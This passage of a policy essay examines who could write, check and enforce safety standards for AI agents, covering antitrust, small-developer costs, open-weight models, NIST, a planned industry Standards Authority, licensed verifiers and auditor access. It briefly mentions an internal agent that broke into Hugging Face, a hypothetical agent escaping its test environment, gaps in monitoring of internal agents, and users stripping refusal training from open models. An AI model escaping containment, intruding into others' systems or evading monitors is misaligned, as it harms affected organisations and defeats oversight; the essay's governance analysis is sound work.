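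Critics distrust the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on development limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can be consistent, because a company that is afraid to hold back alone could sincerely want either a law that binds everyone or permission to make an agreement. But a company that wanted to stop competing would ask for the same permission, so officials should judge a proposal by its terms.

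Most of the antitrust specialists questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate releases, but saw value in guidance from antitrust agencies. One thought a standards organisation could address safety concerns under existing law. Another noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

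The agencies have opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and CEI, a free-market advocacy group, has urged them to cover AI safety. Just Security objects that guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits or state claims. Guidance wasn't enough for cybersecurity, where the agencies issued a reassuring statement in 2014 and Congress still had to pass a law the next year. The objection is serious for companies that want to coordinate delays, as the September lawsuit shows, but it matters less for test methods and report headings, where the legal risk is already low. Antitrust law doesn't excuse a company for keeping its own test results secret, because it can publish them without an agreement with anyone else.

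### What a standard would cost a small developer

Testing costs burden small companies most. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical company that sells purchasing agents to restaurants, had to hire outside attackers every three months at $50,000 a time. That would come to $200,000 a year, or 5% of its $4 million revenue. The same bill would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Large companies also have lawyers to interpret the rules, while Larkspur's 20 employees would have to do this alongside their other work.

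Lawmakers often deal with this by exempting companies below a certain size. One proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, would require AI companies to join a supervised body if they exceeded set levels of computing power, revenue or research spending. The aim is to cover the leading labs without keeping out newcomers. Exempting small companies makes sense for catastrophic risks, which depend mostly on the most capable models. It would work badly for everyday agents, because a supplier loses the same amount to a forged email however large the agent's developer is.

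A better answer is to make compliance cheaper for small companies. Automated tests can be very cheap, as Cartagena and Teixeira's were, so if Larkspur had a free set of attacks to run itself, its main expense would be staff time. The standard could require outside attackers only for agents that can move large sums or change important records without approval. Some small companies would still have agents that failed the tests and that they couldn't afford to fix. That would hurt those companies, but otherwise their customers might have borne the losses from the failures.

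Small companies can also benefit from a shared test. A restaurant owner may trust an agent from Google because of the name, but has no such reason to trust one from a small company like Larkspur. A good result on a test that both companies had taken would be the easiest evidence for Larkspur to offer. Without a shared test, customers who can't judge safety for themselves may choose the company they have heard of.

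### Whether the leaders would write the rules for themselves

Smaller developers worry that a few large companies will shape the rules to protect their own position. Nolan found this concern in reactions to the government's unpublished plan for testing models before release. The administration has made a similar criticism of the large companies' request for broad permission to coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that three leading companies have also discussed creating a body to set the industry's standards.

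Leading developers have good reason to help write a common standard, since they have run more agent tests than anyone else and know where the tests go wrong. Leaving them out could produce tests that don't work, and their involvement doesn't show that a rule is unfair. But they can write rules that favour themselves without bad intentions, because engineers naturally describe good practice in terms of what their own company does. For example, a company that monitors every customer's agent on its own servers might propose requiring monitoring, without considering developers whose customers run the software themselves.

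Outsiders can look for this in the standard's text. A requirement is suspect if it specifies a method when it could have specified a result, because a newcomer may be able to reach the same result more cheaply. For example, "keep a human review team" favours large companies, while "stop at least 99% of unapproved payments in the shared test" lets Larkspur use a simple spending limit. A pass mark just below the leaders' current scores also needs an explanation based on harm. A standard that requires only disclosure is harder to rig, since a company with a poor result can still sell its agent.

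### Developers who stay outside

Companies that adopt a voluntary standard can lose customers to competitors that ignore it. Those likely to stay out include startups, developers in countries that expect different disclosures, and companies that think they would score badly. Some companies haven't joined because nobody has invited them, although the Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

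Makers of open-weight models are the hardest case for a common standard, because anyone can download and change what they release. A company that hosts its own model can block dangerous requests with filters and monitoring. Just Security explains that these safeguards don't constrain a downloaded model, and that a user can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. The original developer's safety report would therefore describe a different model from the one many users run.

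The best open models aren't far behind the best closed ones. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped reduce that lead to between four and six months. If only the makers of closed models followed a standard, agents with similar abilities could soon be on sale without any report. The short lead also weakens the case for agreements to hold a capability back, since a delay by members might gain only a few months.

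This objection is weaker against common tests and reports. Developers of closed models can still improve their products by testing them, and their customers can still compare the results. Outsiders can also examine an open model more easily, because they can run an exact copy without the developer's permission. Z.ai didn't need to publish anything for Feng, Xiong and colleagues to discover how badly GLM-5.3 behaved in Codex. The copy doesn't change unless the user changes it, so test results can stay valid longer than those for a hosted model that its developer keeps updating.

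The duty to report could fall on whoever sells the finished agent. If Larkspur built its agent on a downloaded Chinese model, it would report on that agent just as it would with a model from OpenAI. It couldn't excuse a blank entry by saying the model's maker hadn't joined the standard. No reporting standard will reach people who download a model and build an agent for their own use, including criminals. Companies that want to sell to banks, hospitals or governments are easier to reach, because those customers can refuse to buy from a developer that won't report.

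Outside tests also reduce what a holdout can gain, because hiding a bad score helps a company less if a university or customer publishes it anyway. In the two-company game, this could lower a lone holdout's earnings from 4 to 2, and disclosure would then be worthwhile for companies that trusted each other enough. Outsiders can test any agent they can buy or download, but not agents that a company uses only internally.

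## Who would write the standard and check compliance

A common standard creates three jobs: writing it, checking that developers follow it, and punishing those that don't. Outsiders can't test an agent that its developer never sells, so somebody with a right to look inside the company has to check it. For company accounts in the United States, a private board writes the accounting rules, audit firms check each company's books, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, punishes companies that mislead investors.

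Writing the standard, checking compliance and punishing violations require different strengths. Whoever writes the standard needs expertise and enough independence for smaller companies to trust it. A checker must be able to give a developer bad news without losing its access or income. Whoever punishes violations needs legal power, including over companies that never agreed to the standard.

### NIST as the author

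NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has three parts. In the first, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and publishes voluntary guidelines that industry can turn into standards. The second concerns protocols, the shared rules that let agents from different companies work together. The third is research on agent identity and security, including evaluations to help with "consumer comparison".

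The research strand comes closest to what a customer needs when choosing between two agents. NIST also has long experience in measurement, the weakest part of agent testing. But NIST leaves the final standards to industry, so the companies that can send the most staff to meetings will probably write much of the text.

NIST can't make anyone follow its guidelines, but regulators and customers can. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told financial institutions that the standards may come to influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions. If a supervisor asked a bank whether the bank's AI agents met NIST's guidelines, the bank would ask its suppliers the same question, and even software companies that had no part in developing the guidelines would have to answer.

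### CAISSI as the checker

CAISI, the NIST centre that runs the initiative, already tests models under voluntary agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but points out that neither AI companies nor other agencies are legally required to listen to them. The centre had little influence when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

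It has also lost two directors in 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, adds that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials.

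The halt in publication is only partial. *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* (Khanna, 2026) cites a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that the centre carried out with the UK's AI Security Institute, and the centre released guidance on control incidents in October. The main loss is regular reports on how particular models perform, which customers could have used. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*), and Democratic representative Ro Khanna later asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports.

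Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. They may be right, since officials have found the centre easy to ignore. But if the centre discovered that an agent from one of the Accord's signatories kept escaping from its test environment, the White House would have a reason to keep the finding quiet, because it arranged the Accord. Customers can't rely on a checker that needs permission to publish its findings, even though there is no public evidence that officials have altered a result.

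The centre's small budget is a simpler problem. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan. It says the UK institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none that the American centre found, although the centre may have reported some privately.

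A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the centre's budget to $20 million and write its duties into law. This would make the centre harder to sideline, but the bill wouldn't require developers to submit agents for testing.

### International and European standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, share a committee on AI, which produced ISO 42001. National standards bodies vote on its drafts, so no single government or company controls the outcome. But an ISO standard typically takes about three years, so one begun now might appear in late 2029. That delay would be acceptable for report headings or a definition of an incident, which should stay the same for years, but a list of attacks would be out of date long before anyone could use it.

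European standards have more legal force. The European Commission asks two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that match the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Once the Commission accepts a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way but must then show that its approach meets the requirements, so the standard affects even companies that had no part in writing it.

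The Commission asked in 2023 for these standards to be ready by April 2025. The committees missed that date, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Most agents, such as a browser agent or a restaurant's purchasing agent, aren't high-risk under the Act, so the standards wouldn't cover them even when finished.

These bodies only write. Private certification firms check companies against ISO 42001, and public authorities enforce the AI Act.

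### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the different oversight bodies that the heads of three leading developers proposed in summer 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, that could block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

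Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). SiliconANGLE adds that independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

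*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House considered a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027. By early December they had apparently not announced a launch.

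*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, gives the fullest open account of the plan. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for the work, but nobody had settled how the Authority and CAISI would divide it.

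Possible leaders include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was under consideration as a scientific adviser, though the companies hadn't approached everyone on the list. Barnes would bring rare experience of testing agents. But if the Authority also accredited auditors, METR might apply to be one, so the Authority would need a rule to keep advisers out of such decisions.

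Companies outside the group are suspicious of the plan. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). His accusation remains unanswered because the membership rules are unsettled. Meta and many makers of open-weight models weren't expected to be in the first round of evaluations, although the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

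### How FINRA works and where the comparison fails

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation, but federal law gives it much of its power. A firm that wants to sell securities to the public generally has to register with the SEC and join FINRA. Member firms pay fees, and FINRA's examiners inspect their records. If the examiners find a violation, a FINRA hearing panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also approve, change or veto the rules FINRA writes for its members, as Washington Legal Foundation (2026) explains.

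The Cato Institute describes FINRA membership as practically indispensable, so expulsion can shut a firm out of the industry. *Between Contract and Command*, an article in the Wayne Law Review, calls membership voluntary, which is true in the sense that no one is required to be a broker, but Cato's description is more realistic. Lawfare notes that Congress has used the FINRA model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

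| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by law for most brokers | Rules unsettled, with no law behind them |
| Supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Size | More than 3,200 firms | Three founding companies |

The most serious difference from FINRA is that no law backs the Authority. A developer it expelled could sell the same agent the next day, whereas a broker expelled from FINRA loses its business. The Frontier Model Forum has the same problem. Lawfare observes that the Forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

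The number of members also matters. FINRA would lose little of its funding if an average member left. If the Authority's three founders shared its budget equally, each could take away a third of it by leaving. That could make its chief executive reluctant to issue a damaging report about one of them.

FINRA's examiners also have easier questions to answer than testers of AI agents, who still disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Examiners can compare a broker's trades with the customer's instructions, and the rules on taking a customer's money have been clear for decades.

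Finally, controlling sales would do little about agents that a company uses only internally, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. A FINRA for AI would need the right to inspect test environments as well as finished products.

Congress could supply the missing powers, but a private body that held them would face challenges in court. *Between Contract and Command* examines whether FINRA's own enforcement survives recent Supreme Court decisions on who may hold government power and when a defendant is entitled to a jury. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Such a review protects companies from rivals who might misuse the private body, but it takes time, and an uncontrolled agent in other organisations' systems can do a lot of damage within hours. Emergency orders should therefore come from the public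 supervisor itself.

Even without a law, the Authority could usefully write standards, and it could publish a common incident form within months. It seems much less likely to punish any of the three companies that fund it.

### Licensed private verifiers

Another proposal would have private verifiers compete under government licence. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have called this a "regulatory market". The government would set a required result, such as a maximum rate of unapproved payments, and license verifiers that show they can test for it. Each developer would have to choose a verifier and pay it. If a verifier passed agents that later turned out to be unsafe, the government would take away its licence.

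An early version of SB 813, a bill that California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers that chose to seek certification would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A draft of the federal Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it the job of licensing. Transformer notes that this draft required leading developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

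Private verifiers can pay higher salaries than a government laboratory and can specialise, for example in agents that handle payments. A developer that finds one verifier's method clumsy can try another. But competition also rewards leniency. If customers see only the word "certified", developers have a reason to prefer a verifier that fails 5% of the agents it tests over one that fails 20%. The licensing body can limit this by retesting a random sample of certified agents and publishing each verifier's error rate. It would need its own skilled testers to do this, so a well-funded CAISSI would still be needed under licensing.

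The legal defence in SB 813 is a clever way to encourage developers to seek certification without forcing them to, but it would disadvantage outsiders. If a supplier lost money because Larkspur's purchasing agent obeyed a forged email, a certificate could defeat the supplier's claim, even though the supplier chose neither the agent nor the verifier. It would be fairer to let a court treat certification as evidence that Larkspur had taken care, which the supplier could rebut.

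### What an assessor can conclude

Any checker's conclusions depend on what the developer lets it see. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors will miss a lot if they can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. They argued that auditors also need access to the model's inner workings and to the developer's documents, data and methods.

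| Access | What the assessor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the report is complete and its numbers add up | Whether the numbers are true |
| Queries to the agent | That particular attacks or failures occur | How internal agents behave, and which results the developer left out |
| Inside access | Whether published results match the records, and whether monitors and containment work in trials | Whether the developer hid something, and how the next version will behave |

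The developer of Porter 3.2, the fictional browser agent, reported that attackers succeeded in 24 of 300 scenarios, or 8%. Someone with only the report can confirm the arithmetic and notice that the developer didn't repeat the test of the stop button.

With query access, an assessor can attack Porter directly, which can prove that a weakness exists but is a poor way to rule one out. The outside firm in the specimen report repeated 60 scenarios and succeeded in 7, or about 12%. With so few scenarios, the true rate could be from about 6% to 22%, so the result is consistent with the developer's 8%. Assessors should also use ordinary customer accounts, in case the developer treats a known tester's account differently.

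Inside access lets an assessor check different things. The assessor could find out that the developer had run the test four times and published the best result, read the raw records to see whether the grader had been lenient, or have an engineer stage forbidden actions to see whether the company's monitors notice. Monitors that caught all of 50 independent staged violations might still miss about 6% of similar ones, and perhaps more of the kinds that nobody thought to stage. Even so, inside access is the only kind that covers internal agents. In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in how OpenAI monitors its own agents.

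Proposals for auditing the leading developers differ in how much of this access they would make routine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The paper would make the lowest level a baseline for frontier developers and the next one an early goal for the most advanced. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on third-party assessments is more cautious, treating outside assessment as a supplement to a developer's own work, to be used where it adds something.

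The Forum's approach suits narrow technical questions, such as whether a biology test was hard enough, where the developer knows which expert it needs. It is less suitable for finding problems the developer hasn't noticed or would prefer to leave alone, because the auditor has to be able to choose what to look at. Full inside access creates a security risk, since any outsider who can reach a model's weights or unpublished attacks could leak them. An auditor can often avoid this risk by working on the company's premises and computers.

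### Who pays the assessor, and who may publish

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

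The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much payment mattered by itself. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than an agent's behaviour. Still, the same combination of changes could work for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, a public body could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat a few tests. Random assignment would be difficult at first because there are so few qualified auditors, but a rule against auditing the same developer for many years in a row would help.

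METR has said that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models. It therefore has no fee to lose, but it still needs developers' cooperation for future evaluations, and donors are unlikely to pay for tests of every office agent. Government funding avoids both problems but brings the political problems that CAISI has had.

Control over what assessors publish matters as much as how they are paid. OpenAI said in November 2025 that its outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements, that it reviews what they publish for confidential material and accuracy, and that their payment never depends on the results. The payment term is a real protection, but a review for accuracy can turn into a negotiation over tone, and readers see only the final version.

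A standard could give the developer a fixed period, such as 30 days, to correct errors and ask for the removal of working attacks or trade secrets. The assessor would have the final say on everything else and state what kind of material it removed. If the two disagreed about a finding, the report would include both views. The assessor should also be free to warn a third party immediately if it discovers that an agent has entered that party's systems.

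Auditors are due under the White House Accord by 31 December, but the commitments that Stan and The Jerusalem Post describe don't specify what an auditor may see or who qualifies. As of early November, according to ABC News, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor companies' compliance. One signatory could give its auditor months of access to logs and staff, while another pays a firm to spend two weeks reading its policies. Each company could show what access it had agreed to by publishing its contract with the auditor, with only the fee and security details removed.

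### Matching the candidates to the jobs

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Reach over non-members | Power to punish | Best job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISSI | High, but few staff | From industry, fairly good; from the White House, weak | Only through buyers and supervisors | None | Writing test methods; rechecking auditors |
| ISO and IEC | Good on management, limited on agents | Good, though companies supply many experts | Through buyers and national laws | None | Definitions and report headings |
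| CEN and CENELEC | Similar | Similar | Strong in the EU for high-risk systems | None | Standards that support EU law |
| Standards Authority | Very high | Weak | None yet | Not set out | Incident forms and first drafts |
| Licensed verifiers | Could be high | Depends on who assigns and pays them | Depends on the law | Can withdraw a certificate | Checking |

None of the bodies in the table can fine a developer, which is probably for the best. A body that both wrote the tests and punished failures would be reluctant to admit that a test was bad, because companies it had fined would ask for refunds. Public authorities that already have the power to penalize developers could do so instead: the EU AI Office, California's attorney general and, from January, New York's Department of Financial Services.

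New York may be the easiest place to combine the three jobs, because its department can also write rules. It could require large developers to report in a format drafted by NIST or an international committee, and to have an outside auditor confirm the contents. Even a developer that had refused to join the Standards Authority would have to comply. The department would need to adopt a dated version of the format and review each update itself. Otherwise, a private committee could change New York law by revising the format.
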